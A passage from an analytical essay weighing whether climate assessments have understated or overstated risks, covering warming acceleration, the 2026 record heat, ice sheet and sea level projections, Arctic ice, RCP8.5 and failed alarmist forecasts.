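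In 2020 an international rule sharply reduced the sulfur in ship fuel, which removed aerosols over the oceans and provided something close to an experiment. Hansen's group estimates that the change added 0.5 watts per square meter to global forcing, while several other studies put the effect nearer to 0.1. From this and from evidence about past climates, Hansen's group puts climate sensitivity at about 4.5°C. That is above the IPCC's likely range but inside its very likely range, which ends at 5°C. The IPCC therefore treated this value as possible but unlikely, and the dispute is about whether it should be the central estimate.

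Michael Mann, a climate scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, replies that warming remains within the range the models projected. Hausfather has said Hansen's numbers are at the high end of available estimates and closer to a worst case, though he doesn't think anyone can confidently say they are wrong.

Whether Mann's reply holds depends on which models one uses. Recent warming is within the range of the newest models, even after researchers exclude those that project the most warming. It is above the range of the 2013 report's models if the trend is measured from a late enough year. Falling within the range is also a weak test because the range is wide. If warming kept landing near one end of it, the projections would be biased even if warming never fell outside the range.

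Lenssen (2026) notes in *How robust is our accelerometer?* that the models' scenarios date from more than 15 years ago and do not include the shipping rule or China's rapid reduction in air pollution. If aerosols fell faster than the modelers assumed, a model could project too little warming and still be right about the physics. Correcting the forcing for this requires knowing how strongly aerosols cool the planet, and Hansen and his critics disagree about that. The disagreement also affects earlier evaluations of models. If aerosol cooling has been stronger than the standard estimates, the true forcing has been weaker, and some of the models that Hausfather and colleagues judged about right were not sensitive enough.

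### Has warming accelerated?

Hansen's paper said that global warming had accelerated but did not test whether the change was statistically significant. Foster and Rahmstorf tested this with five temperature records. They estimated how much of the variation since 1950 came from El Niño and La Niña, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun. They then subtracted these influences and checked whether a straight line could still describe the warming since 1970.

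Fitting a curve to the adjusted data showed acceleration with more than 98% confidence in all five records. A second method, which allowed the warming rate to change once, found a change in 2013 or 2014 with more than 99% confidence. By this method, the world has since warmed by 0.34°C to 0.42°C per decade, depending on the record.

Neither test reaches 95% confidence on the raw data, so the result depends on the adjustment. It also depends partly on the latest years, because without 2023 and 2024 the second test reaches 95% for only two of the five records. The two methods give different estimates of the current rate of warming, and the curve gives the lower one, 0.25°C to 0.29°C per decade.

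Nathan Lenssen of the Colorado School of Mines thinks the methods are generally sound. His main criticism is that Foster and Rahmstorf's tests did not include the uncertainty from removing El Niño's influence, which nobody can do perfectly. Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014* reports that Hausfather was also cautious about the finding. A few months earlier, though, he had written that there was increasingly strong evidence for a rate of human-caused warming close to 0.3°C per decade.

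Even if the acceleration is real, it does not show that scientists underestimated warming, because their models also projected one. Lenssen found that the average warming rate in the newest models, excluding the hot ones, rose from 0.18°C per decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30°C in 2013–2025. Foster and Rahmstorf agree that the observations are within the range of the models. The remaining dispute is over the difference between about 0.3°C and about 0.4°C per decade, and how much of it is natural.

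### The heat of 2026

The latest data come from an extreme year. *The first month above 2C* (Hausfather, 2026) reports that November 2026 was 2.05°C warmer than the 1850–1900 average in ERA5, the dataset kept by the European climate service Copernicus. It was the first month above 2°C, and it beat the previous record by 0.27°C. According to *'Crazy' November record heat was so far above normal* (Scripps News, 2026), many climate models had not projected such warmth for another seven or eight years.

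That comparison overstates the models' error. An El Niño that may become the strongest ever measured is under way, and Hausfather estimates that November was 0.59°C above the long-term trend. The peak months of earlier large El Niños were 0.35°C to 0.45°C above it. Single months have always reached a given level of warming well before the 20-year average. The first month above 1°C came in 1990, but the average did not reach 1°C until 2011. ERA5 also shows faster recent warming than the other four records that Foster and Rahmstorf used. The groups that keep the other records have not yet published their November figures, and some may be below 2°C.

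The underlying trend is more informative. Hausfather estimates that it has risen from 1.14°C in early 2016 to 1.48°C now. *State of the climate* (Hausfather, 2026) also reports that the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy the planet absorbs and the energy it sends back to space, has grown from around 0.5 watts per square meter in the 2000s to around 1.25 over the past decade. This fits Hansen's account, but we can't tell from it how much of the change comes from cleaner air and how much from the way clouds respond to warming.

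Hansen's group predicted in April that 2026 would be the warmest year on record, and presented the forecast as a test of its understanding against other scientists'. In early June Hausfather put the chance at about 27%. By November 3 he had raised it to 67% for the average of six temperature records, and he titled one of his posts *Why Hansen may end up being right about 2026*. If Hansen is right, he will deserve credit for the forecast, but a strong enough El Niño could produce a record year whether climate sensitivity is 3°C or 4.5°C.

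Hausfather expects 2027 to be even hotter, at about 1.7°C, but that will not settle the matter either. His group recently estimated that human-caused warming is 0.27°C per decade. A rate of 0.4°C would add only 0.13°C more over ten years. Natural variability can shift a single year's temperature by about twice that much, so scientists will need several years of data from after this El Niño to tell the two rates apart.

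## Have projections of sea level and polar ice been too low?

Sea level and polar ice provide the strongest evidence for the least-drama claim. For more than a decade, assessments underestimated the ice sheets' contribution to sea level, and Arctic summer ice shrank much faster than models had projected. Some of these gaps have since narrowed, and two well-known high estimates now look too high for the periods scientists can check or model best.

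### The sea level gap of 2007

Brysse and colleagues took their main sea level comparison from *Recent Climate Observations Compared to Projections* (Rahmstorf, Cazenave and colleagues, 2007). The best estimate in the IPCC's 2001 report was that sea level would rise by less than 2 mm a year from 1990. Satellites measured a rise of 3.3 ± 0.4 mm a year from 1993 to 2006, and tide gauges showed slightly less. The sea was rising along the upper limit of the IPCC's range, which allowed for uncertainty about ice on land.

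That is a large gap, but the ice sheets caused little of it. Rahmstorf and colleagues attributed most of the rapid rise to seawater expanding as it warmed and to melting glaciers outside the polar regions, with a small but quickly growing share from the ice sheets. They also warned that natural variability could explain much of the gap.

The gap was probably somewhat smaller than the satellite measurements showed. In 2015 Christopher Watson of the University of Tasmania and colleagues found that the first satellite in the series had drifted, which made the rise in the 1990s look too fast. Their corrected rate for 1993 to 2014 was between 2.6 and 2.9 mm a year, still well above 2 mm.

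Natural variability has become a less convincing explanation, because the rise did not slow down afterward. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster 2026) puts the average rate at 1.69 mm a year for 1976–1995, 3.37 mm for 1996–2015 and 3.67 mm for 2006–2025. Between 2018 and 2025 it was 3.84 mm. The 2001 projections also had the sea rising faster over time, and their figure of less than 2 mm applied to the first years, so it should not be compared with today's rate.

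### A good total from wrong parts

An older IPCC projection was much more accurate. According to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, Torbjörn Törnqvist, Sönke Dangendorf and colleagues (2025) compared the IPCC's 1996 report with three decades of satellite data. The report projected that the sea would most likely rise by almost 8 cm over 30 years, and it rose by 9 cm. But the report underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm.

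The total was only about 1 cm too low, so the other parts of the projection must together have been about 1 cm too high. *Sea levels are rising as predicted* (2025), a news account of the study, explains that the IPCC slightly overestimated the expansion of seawater. The IPCC treated Greenland and Antarctica as negligible, although they later supplied nearly a quarter of the rise. It also missed some of the water people pump out of the ground, which eventually reaches the sea. This omission lowered the projection further, so the overestimates elsewhere must have offset part of it too.

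Errors that offset each other in one period may not do so in the next. Suppose a projection includes 8 cm of sea level rise from expanding water and glaciers and nothing from ice sheets, while the real figures are 7 cm and 2 cm. The total is 1 cm too low. If the ice sheets contribute 6 cm over the following 30 years and the other figures stay the same, the total will be 5 cm too low. The projection leaves out ice sheets in both periods, but in the first, the overestimate for water and glaciers offsets half of that error.

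An official who relied on the 1996 report to build a sea wall for an 8 cm rise would have been well served, but the accurate total would have misled anyone who took it as a sign that scientists understood the ice sheets. Törnqvist and his colleagues emphasize the success and consider it good evidence that scientists can make credible projections. They also see a warning in the ice sheets, because the IPCC missed both the effect of warming water beneath Antarctic ice and the speed at which Greenland's glaciers would flow into the sea.

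A general preference for mild conclusions, as the least-drama claim proposes, should have lowered projections of both the expansion of water and ice's contribution to sea level rise. But scientists overestimated expansion and underestimated the contribution from ice. This pattern fits a simpler explanation, that they could calculate the expansion of water reasonably well but not the flow of ice. The IPCC's next two reports also lacked a good way to project faster ice flow, so the shortfalls look like one omission repeated in three reports and should not count as three independent misses.

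### Ice loss since the 1990s

*Mass balance of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets from 1992* (Otosaka, 2023) estimates the loss by combining satellite measurements of the ice's height and gravity with calculations of how much snow falls on the ice sheets and how much ice leaves them. The last column of the table converts the loss to sea level rise, using the fact that about 360 billion tons of ice raise the sea by 1 mm.

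| Period | Greenland's loss (billion tons a year) | Antarctica's loss (billion tons a year) | Combined effect on sea level (mm a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1996 | 35 | 70 | 0.3 |
| 1997–2001 | 48 | 19 | 0.2 |
| 2002–2006 | 180 | 62 | 0.7 |
| 2007–2011 | 280 | 130 | 1.1 |
| 2012–2016 | 213 | 150 | 1.0 |
| 2017–2020 | 257 | 115 | 1.0 |

The combined rate of ice loss was about six times as high in 2007–2011 as it had been ten years earlier, but then it stopped rising. The IPCC wrote its 2007 report during the increase, and the rate soon more than doubled from the 0.4 mm a year it had estimated for 1993–2003.

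The period a researcher chooses therefore affects whether the projections look too low. Imdieke's *Ice Sheet Loss from Greenland and Antarctica Track Worst-case IPCC AR5 Projections*, a summary from a group that campaigns to protect snow and ice, reports that the ice sheets added 12.3 mm to sea level between 2007 and 2017. This matched the most pessimistic projections in the IPCC's 2013 report. But those years include the fastest loss in the table. If the comparison ran to 2024, the ice sheets' contribution would probably fall lower in the projected range.

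Camargo's *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* filtered natural variability out of the satellite record and compared the remainder with projections for each part of the ocean. The two agreed, within the projections' 90% range, over 96% of the ocean's area. But the projections tended to be too high for the sea-level change caused by water moving between land and ocean, which includes water from melting ice. Newer projections therefore have a mixed record, unlike the older projections of ice sheets.

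### Hansen's doubling example

In his 2007 paper on reticence, Hansen illustrated how fast the sea might rise if emissions kept growing. He supposed that the ice sheets would add 1 cm between 2005 and 2015, and that this amount would double every decade until most of the West Antarctic ice sheet was gone. They would then add 256 cm between 2085 and 2095, bringing the total since 2005 to about 5 meters. Hansen admitted that he could not prove the doubling time was right, but he was confident that it gave a far better estimate than a linear rise.

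Half of the 5 meters comes in the last decade, and the first three decades contribute only 7 cm. Nobody would see the catastrophe in the sea level record for a long time, which is why Hansen warned that waiting was dangerous. For the same reason, a test today can use only the figures for the first two decades, the smallest in the series.

The first number was right, since Otosaka's averages imply that the ice sheets added about 1.0 cm from 2005 through 2014. The example implies 2 cm for the next decade, but the same averages give only about 0.6 cm for the six years from 2015 through 2020. To reach 2 cm, the ice sheets would have had to add 1.4 cm in the remaining four years. That is 3.5 mm a year, nearly as much as the sea rose in those years from all causes combined.

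Nothing like that happened. In *Antarctica Ice Mass Loss Since 2002 From Satellite Time Variable Gravity Missions*, Velicogna found that Antarctica's loss paused between 2019 and 2024 because more snow fell. Greenland has lost ice more slowly since 2012, after a series of colder summers. NOAA puts Greenland's average loss for 2003–2024 at 219 billion tons a year. If Greenland lost that much each year from 2021 through 2024 and Antarctica lost nothing in those years, the two ice sheets raised sea level by about 0.9 cm from 2015 through 2024. If both lost ice at Velicogna's average rate for 2002–2025 throughout the decade, they raised it by 1.0 cm.

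So the ice sheets added about half of what Hansen's doubling example implied, but more than twice the 0.4 cm they would have added at the 1993–2003 rate.

In *Supplementary Material for "Global Warming has Accelerated"*, published with their 2025 paper, Hansen's group accepts that a ten-year doubling time for ice loss fit the data through 2014 but not afterward. They write that the slowdown is probably temporary, and they still expect several meters of sea level rise within the lifetime of today's young people if greenhouse gases and other human influences continue to grow rapidly. They also point out that extra snowfall hides some of the melting when satellites weigh the ice sheets. The hidden melting matters for ocean currents, which respond to fresh water entering the sea at the coast, but it does not strengthen the sea level example, because snow that stays on an ice sheet is water that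 has left the ocean.

Ten years of data are enough to reject a steady doubling every decade from 2005. They are not enough to tell us what the ice sheets will do by 2095. With the same starting point, several paths are possible:

| Path of ice loss after 2005–2015 | Added in 2015–2025 | Total by 2095 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 10 years | 2 cm | 511 cm |
| Stays level for a decade, then doubles every 10 years | 1 cm | 256 cm |
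| Doubles every 20 years | 1.4 cm | 52 cm |
| Never grows | 1 cm | 9 cm |

The measured figure fits the second and fourth rows equally well, though one total is nearly thirty times the other. It fits the third row less well, but a few snowy years could explain the difference. Velicogna found an earlier pause in Antarctica from 2002 to 2007, just before the loss sped up. The glaciers that flow into the Amundsen Sea, the part of West Antarctica that worries scientists most, lost an average of 124 billion tons a year from 2002 to 2025 because they were flowing faster. Most of the snow that offset this loss fell in East Antarctica and on the Antarctic Peninsula. If snowfall returns to normal, the total loss will rise again even if the glaciers do not speed up.

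### Arctic sea ice and Arctic warming

Arctic sea ice is one of the clearest cases in which models underestimated ice loss, though its melting hardly changes sea level because the ice is already floating. Scientists usually track its extent each September, when it is smallest. In 2007 Julienne Stroeve and colleagues reported that September extent had fallen by 7.8% per decade between 1953 and 2006. The models prepared for that year's IPCC report showed an average decline of 2.5% per decade.

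Comparing the observed ice loss only with the average of many model runs is misleading. Natural fluctuations differ from run to run and mostly cancel in the average, but they don't cancel in the single record of the real Arctic, which could have been in an unusually warm phase. Stroeve and her colleagues therefore also looked at individual runs. Depending on the period, few or none showed ice declining as quickly as it had in the Arctic. Natural variability could still have contributed to the decline, but was unlikely to explain all of it.

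In 2012 Arctic sea ice shrank to about 3.4 million square kilometers, a record low that still stands. Thoman's *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum* (2026) puts the 2026 minimum at 4.60 million. He finds no significant trend since 2007, although a typical minimum is now 34% below the average of the early 1980s. NSIDC's *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026) notes that the 20 lowest minimums in the satellite record all occurred in the last 20 years.

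The pause suggests that natural variability made the earlier loss look faster than the long-term trend. In 2025 Mark England and colleagues found that climate models fairly often produce pauses of this length while greenhouse gases continue to rise. If a natural cycle is now slowing the loss, one may also have sped it up before 2007, when scientists first described the models as too mild. Even so, the Arctic had lost far more ice before the pause than the models of 2007 showed, so the pause does not mean they were right.

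Arctic temperatures raise the same difficulty. Mika Rantanen and colleagues found in 2022 that the Arctic had warmed nearly four times as fast as the world since 1979. In the models the ratio averaged less than three, and very few runs reached four. But a model's ratio can be too low because its global warming is too high, even if its Arctic warming is right. If the Arctic warms by 3°C and the world by 0.75°C, the ratio is 4. A model that gets the Arctic right but warms the world 25% too much will have a ratio of 3.2. Many of the newest models do warm the world too much. In 2024 Wenyu Zhou and colleagues argued that natural variability had also raised the observed ratio, and that human influence alone warms the Arctic about three times as fast as the globe.

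From 1979 to about 2014, climate models underestimated the loss of Arctic sea ice, but they also showed Antarctic sea ice shrinking when it grew slightly. Anyone who counts the Arctic as evidence of understatement should also count the Antarctic. Antarctic sea ice then fell sharply, and NSIDC reports that the 2026 winter maximum was probably the third lowest on record.

Modelers don't choose a model's sea ice trend directly, so it is unclear how a dislike of drama could affect these results. In its supplement, Hansen's group suggests one possible way, which is that modelers must set many parameters that observations do not fix, and they tend to prefer a stable model. Stefan Rahmstorf has worried for years that this preference could make ocean currents harder to disrupt in models than in reality. The group concedes that the effect is difficult, perhaps impossible, to quantify. If the effect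 exists, a model could understate sudden changes because its builders took stability as a sign that it worked.

### The rise and fall of the ice cliff estimate

In 2016 Robert DeConto and David Pollard calculated in *Nature* that Antarctica alone could raise the sea by more than a meter by 2100 and by more than 15 meters by 2500 if emissions continued unabated.

Much of this came from a process called marine ice cliff instability. As the air warms, meltwater can run into cracks in a floating ice shelf and split it apart. If the shelf disappears, it may leave a cliff where the ice sheet meets the sea. Ice is too weak to support a cliff more than about 100 meters above the water, so a taller one collapses. In much of West Antarctica the ground slopes downward inland and the ice gets thicker, so the next cliff may be taller still, and the collapse could continue into the interior.

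DeConto and Pollard included this process because earlier models had trouble melting enough ice to explain how high the sea stood in past warm periods. During the last interglacial, between about 129,000 and 116,000 years ago, the world was only 0.5°C to 1.5°C warmer than before industrialization, but the sea was probably several meters higher than now, according to *Already Too Warm for the Ice Sheets* (2025). Collapsing cliffs were a possible explanation for how such modest warming had removed so much ice.

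Later studies lowered the estimate for 2100. In 2019 Tamsin Edwards and colleagues reanalyzed the 2016 model runs. With cliff collapse and very high emissions, they found that the most likely contribution by 2100 was 45 cm. Without cliff collapse, they found at least a 95% chance that it would be below 43 cm, and the model could still reproduce past high sea levels. In 2021 DeConto, Pollard and several colleagues published a revised model that kept the cliff process. Its central estimate for very high emissions was 34 cm, about a third of the 2016 figure.

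More recent work has made a runaway collapse this century look less likely. In 2024 Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues simulated what would happen if Thwaites Glacier, one of the largest on the Amundsen Sea, suddenly lost its ice shelf. In the simulations, the ice behind the new cliff flowed faster and thinned, which lowered the cliff before it could start a chain of collapses. The study covered one glacier over one century, so cliff collapse could still matter elsewhere or later.

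This episode counts against a simple version of the least-drama claim. A leading journal published a frightening estimate that relied on a process nobody had seen at that scale, and planners used it. In 2017 a US government report on coastal flooding added an extreme scenario of 2.5 meters of global sea level rise by 2100, partly because of the new research on Antarctica. The report's 2022 successor dropped that scenario as less plausible.

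The speed of the correction may support the claim. Researchers published a lower estimate within three years, while the IPCC's older and milder treatment of ice flow lasted from the 1990s until after 2007. This would make sense if scientists check alarming results harder than reassuring ones, as Freudenburg and Muselli argued. But the IPCC's treatment was also harder to correct. Edwards and her colleagues could reanalyze an existing model, whereas the IPCC needed a new generation of ice-sheet models and years of satellite data. DeConto and Pollard also lowered their own figure, though they had little reason to want it lower.

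The IPCC kept the idea in its reports after the estimates fell. Its latest reports include a separate dashed curve for ice-sheet processes that it considers unlikely but cannot rule out. Turner (2023), in *Illustrative Multi Centennial Projections of Global Mean Sea Level Rise*, notes that the 2021 report also mentioned a possible rise of more than 15 meters by 2300 under very high emissions, based on DeConto's revised model. The revision lowered the estimated danger for this century much more than the danger over several centuries, when most of the ice would be lost.

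Some scientists think the projections for this century are still too low. ICCI's *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026) summarizes an April 2026 Royal Society paper. According to the paper, ice-sheet models still cannot adequately represent some processes, and planning for at least 1 meter of rise by 2100 may be necessary. One meter is about the top of the IPCC's likely range for very high emissions, so a government could follow this advice without assuming that any ice cliff will collapse.

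## How often have climate scientists erred toward too much drama?

Several well-known climate warnings have turned out to be wrong. The least-drama claim is mainly about assessments, so how much these warnings count against it depends on who made them. A false alarm from one scientist, like Bernhard Ulrich's about the German forests, is weak evidence against the claim, particularly if colleagues rejected the warning at the time. A body of research that leaned toward alarm would be stronger evidence, since assessors rely on that research. An assessment that overstated the danger would be the strongest evidence.

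### An ice-free Arctic by 2016

In December 2007, a few months after Arctic sea ice had shrunk to a record low, Al Gore cited two forecasts in his Nobel lecture. One was that the summer ice could be gone in less than 22 years, and the other was that it could be gone in as little as seven. RealClimate's *But you said the ice was going to disappear in 10 years!* (2025) traces the seven-year forecast to Wieslaw Maslowski of the US Naval Postgraduate School. Maslowski ran one of the most detailed ice models of the time, but he made the forecast by fitting a straight line to the model's ice volumes for past years and extending it to zero, rather than by using the model to simulate the future.

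*Could Arctic summers be sea ice-free in three years' time?* (Pidcock, 2013) quotes a projection published in 2012. According to that projection, less than 9,000 cubic kilometers of ice remained in the autumn of 2007, and at the recent rate of loss it would last nine more years, "until 2016 ± 3 years". Peter Wadhams, an ocean physicist at Cambridge, used a curve that fell ever more steeply. Carbon Brief's *Do we know when the Arctic will be sea ice free* reports that he told the *Scotsman* the ice would "be all gone by 2015".

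Scientists usually call the Arctic ice-free when less than 1 million square kilometers of ice remain. Even the record low of 2012 was more than three times that.

Both men had extrapolated from a short, noisy record without accounting for how thin ice grows back faster in winter than thick ice, which slows the loss. The same method gave very different dates when applied to the ice's area instead of its volume. When Gavin Schmidt asked Wadhams at a Royal Society workshop in 2014 whether his curve had any physical basis, Wadhams said no.

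Most of their colleagues were unconvinced from the start, so this was an error by a few individuals. Mark Serreze of the National Snow and Ice Data Center told Pidcock that an ice-free summer by 2016 was "extremely unlikely", although he had said that one might happen as early as 2030. Some scientists bet money against the extreme forecasts and won.

The standard climate models of the time, by contrast, underestimated how fast Arctic sea ice would shrink, although Gavin Schmidt (2025), in *Predicted Arctic sea ice trends over time*, finds that the newest ones are about right. Schmidt suggests that wild forecasts are perhaps to be expected when mainstream models aren't credible. If so, the models' understatement helped Maslowski's exaggerated forecast spread, because journalists who knew that the official projections were too slow had some reason to listen to him.

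### The methane pulse

Wadhams also contributed to a more frightening warning. In 2013 he and two colleagues, Gail Whiteman and Chris Hope, estimated in *Nature* that a release of 50 billion tons of methane from the seabed north of Siberia would cost the world about $60 trillion. Methane is a powerful greenhouse gas, and some of it lies frozen under the sea in ice-like solids called hydrates. In their main scenario, the gas escaped between 2015 and 2025. They took the figure of 50 billion tons from Natalia Shakhova and her colleagues, who had suggested that this much could escape abruptly at any time.

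Pidcock notes that many scientists thought the scenario implausible. The atmosphere contains about 5 billion tons of methane, so the pulse would have been ten times that amount. Between 2015 and 2025 the amount in the atmosphere rose by about 5%, or roughly a quarter of a billion tons, and most researchers attribute the rise mainly to wetlands, farming and fossil fuels.

In 2013 the IPCC judged that a catastrophic release of methane from hydrates this century was very unlikely. That less dramatic conclusion has held up so far, and a critic who had accused the IPCC of reticence on this point would have been wrong.

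### Seventy-nine predictions of catastrophe

In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe, going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a release from their university, Carnegie Mellon, reports that the dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020 and that all 48 predictions were wrong. The predicted catastrophe was an average of 22 years away in the 11 predictions made before 2000 and 21 years away in the 68 later ones.

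The record of 0 for 48 is weak evidence about which way scientists lean, because Rode and Fischbeck looked for predictions of catastrophe, and such a collection could hardly include a danger that someone had understated. Rode also points out that people can only observe a truly apocalyptic forecast failing. The 48 predictions are not independent either, because some people made several, including the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the then Prince Charles, both named in the release. Some of Charles's warnings said that ecosystems would collapse irretrievably unless people acted by a certain date. Such a warning is not refuted when the date passes without a collapse, since the collapse could come later, although replacing each deadline with a new one makes the warning hard to take seriously.

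Many of the people who forecast catastrophe were not scientists. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, while the others did so in less than half of theirs. Forecasts that mentioned uncertainty turned up less often in web searches, so the public probably sees the less careful forecasts more often. That would make climate scientists look more alarmist than they are. Still, about a fifth of the scientists' forecasts did not mention uncertainty.

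### How a worst case became "business as usual"

The strongest case against the least-drama claim involves a large body of research. Before the IPCC's 2013 report, climate modelers needed new emissions scenarios sooner than researchers could work out full accounts of future population and economic growth. They received four stopgap scenarios, each named after its radiative forcing in 2100. The highest, RCP8.5, reached 8.5 watts per square meter.

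RCP8.5 assumed rapid population growth, slow technological progress and no climate policy. Carbon dioxide emissions would triple by 2100 and coal use would grow fivefold. When oil ran short later in the century, people would make vehicle fuel from coal. The world would be almost 5°C warmer than before industrialization.

RCP8.5's creators meant it as a high-end case, with more forcing than about 90% of the no-policy scenarios then available. *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* (Hausfather 2019) explains how it came to look like a forecast. It was the only one of the four RCP scenarios without climate policy, so it was tempting to use it as a baseline for the other three, although its developers had warned against this. Keywan Riahi and colleagues had also described it as "a high-emission business as usual scenario", and other researchers repeated the phrase without "high-emission".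 Riahi told Hausfather that he wished he had been clearer. The fuller scenarios, which included milder futures without climate policy, came out in 2017, about five years late. By then hundreds of papers had called RCP8.5 business as usual.

A study that used RCP8.5 could still be right about what would happen in a world almost 5°C warmer, but the mistake was telling readers that the world was heading for that much warming.

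The survey of IPCC authors by Wynes and colleagues offers weak evidence that researchers were affected too. Those who work on impacts, and often use such scenarios as inputs, gave a median chance of 60% that warming would reach 3°C by 2100, while those who work on cutting emissions gave 40%. Wynes and colleagues had expected the second group to be more optimistic because it would know the recent emissions literature better. But the groups did not differ significantly on the other three questions.

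Researchers disagreed about how unlikely RCP8.5 was. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for it. Energy experts in one survey gave it a 5% chance in a world without climate policy, but a study co-written by the economist William Nordhaus found a 35% chance that the world would exceed it. In 2020 Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended it as the best match for emissions up to the middle of the century. According to Woodwell Climate Research Center's *"Worst case" CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*, the scenario's total emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the actual total. That is weak evidence about 2100, because the scenarios differ most in the later decades.

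In 2022 the IPCC said that people should not present scenarios like RCP8.5 as business as usual (page 386 of a chapter led by Riahi, according to Climate Matters' *RCP-8.5*). That warning does not really answer the economist Richard Tol, who complains in *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* (2022) that high-emission scenarios dominate the latest round of reports, and that the IPCC knew of the criticism but mostly kept silent.

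### What replaced RCP8.5

*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes the scenarios for the next IPCC report. It states that the emissions in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible" because renewable energy is cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and emissions have grown less than the scenario assumed. For *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model.

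| Scenario | Carbon dioxide emitted, 2024–2100 (billion tons) | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (old highest) | 7,600 | 4.7°C |
| SSP3-7.0 (old second highest) | 5,140 | 3.7°C |
| High (new highest) | 3,820 | 3.3°C |
| Medium (policies stay as in 2025) | 2,810 | 2.9°C |

President Trump said the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. In *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, Gavin Schmidt (2026) called such accounts bad-faith descriptions of a normal update.

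Part of the drop is real progress. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) estimate that an average no-policy scenario would have led to about 3.5°C of warming, compared with about 2.8°C under current policies, though they stress that nobody can know what the world would have done without climate policy. That 0.7°C improvement explains part of the roughly 1.7°C gap between RCP8.5 and current policies. The remaining 1°C is roughly how much a reader overestimated warming by treating the worst case as the expected one.

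Very high warming remains possible even with lower emissions, because the climate may be more sensitive than expected. The range for the new High scenario extends to 4.4°C in 2100, and temperatures keep rising after that. The old scenarios were also too optimistic at the low end. The lowest had emissions falling steeply from 2020, which did not happen, and its replacement allows almost three times as much carbon dioxide after 2023.

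Brysse and colleagues (2013) counted emissions near the top of the range in scenarios developed in 1999 as fitting the pattern of underestimation. The surge in coal use during the 2000s that pushed emissions that high also made RCP8.5, a later scenario, look reasonable. By Brysse and colleagues' reasoning, emissions far below RCP8.5 would be evidence of exaggeration. It is better to count neither. But hundreds of papers wrongly called RCP8.5 "business as usual", which is a claim about what is likely.

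Even so, researchers had ordinary reasons to use RCP8.5. Strong forcing makes the effect of greenhouse gases easier to distinguish from natural variability, and a familiar scenario lets researchers compare new results with old ones. Pielke, one of the scenario's most persistent critics, says the bias could arise without misconduct or intent. The case shows that a field can drift toward alarm without anyone wanting it to, much as Freudenburg and Muselli argued it can drift toward reassurance.

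### A retracted estimate of economic damage

In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research estimated in *Nature* that climate change would leave global income in 2049 about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been, almost regardless of future emissions. They based the estimate on a comparison of weather and economic output in more than 1,600 regions over about 40 years. A network of central banks used the research in scenarios that help banks test their exposure to climate risk.

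In 2025 Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang showed that the results depended heavily on faulty data from one country, Uzbekistan. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss by 2100 under high emissions fell from 62% to 23%. Another critic, Christof Schötz, argued that the paper had understated its uncertainty by treating neighboring regions as more independent than they are. *Nature* retracted the paper in December 2025.

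Kotz and his colleagues corrected the data, changed some of their methods and lowered their mid-century estimate to 17%, while their range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. If that revision is sound, the original central estimate was only slightly too high and the main fault was overconfidence. The original estimate of long-term damage was almost three times too high if the critics are right. But this was only one paper, and other economists found the problem in less than two years. Bad data from one country could just as easily have made the damage look too small, though a paper with that result might not have drawn the central banks' attention or as many people eager to check it.

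### Do journals favor alarming results?

If journals prefer striking results, published research as a whole will overstate the danger even if each paper is honest. In 2008 Patrick Michaels, a climatologist and prominent skeptic, looked at about a year of papers in *Science* and *Nature*. Papers reporting that climate change was worse than expected far outnumbered those reporting that it was milder. He reasoned that surprises should split about evenly if earlier forecasts were unbiased, and concluded that the journals were filtering out good news.

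Freudenburg and Muselli found a similar imbalance in newspapers but drew the opposite conclusion, that the earlier consensus had been too mild. We can't tell which conclusion is right from the imbalance without knowing what researchers found but did not publish.

Later studies tried to detect the missing results statistically, and they disagree:

- In 2017 Christian Harlos, Tim Edgell and Johan Hollander examined 1,154 results from 120 papers and found no sign that authors were leaving out statistically insignificant ones. But the effects in the papers' abstracts were larger than those in the main text, especially in prestigious journals.
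- In 2015 Tomas Havranek and colleagues examined 809 estimates of the social cost of carbon, the economic damage from emitting one more ton. Estimates too uncertain to rule out zero damage were less likely to appear, which would push the published average up.
- In 2022 Jeff Clements and colleagues reviewed 91 studies of how more acidic seawater affects the behavior of fish. The first studies found very large effects, and most of the effect had vanished in later ones.

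The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, because these studies covered different subjects. A small experiment on fish is more likely to produce a lucky result than a global temperature record is. None of the three studies tested the IPCC's projections of temperature or sea level. But the finding about abstracts resembles that of Galiani and colleagues, who found that the IPCC's summaries also leaned toward the higher figures in the underlying text.

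### A false alarm in an assessment

The IPCC's most embarrassing error overstated the danger. Its 2007 volume on impacts said that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035, or perhaps sooner, if the world kept warming at its current rate. The IPCC had taken the date from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 magazine article. Many of these glaciers are hundreds of meters thick and could not melt nearly that fast. The IPCC admitted the mistake in January 2010.

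The claim was one passage in a volume of more than 900 pages and did not appear in the Summary for Policymakers. It came from Working Group II, whereas Brysse and colleagues had mainly accused Working Group I of understatement. Working Group I's clearest overestimate was its 1990 projection of warming.

### Six out of seven

Suppose someone compares seven projections with outcomes and finds that six were too low. If each projection was independently as likely to be too low as too high, there are 2⁷, or 128, equally likely patterns. One has all seven too low, and seven have exactly six too low, so the probability of six or more being too low is 8 in 128, or 6.25%. For someone who would have been just as interested in six overestimates, the relevant probability is twice that, or 12.5%.

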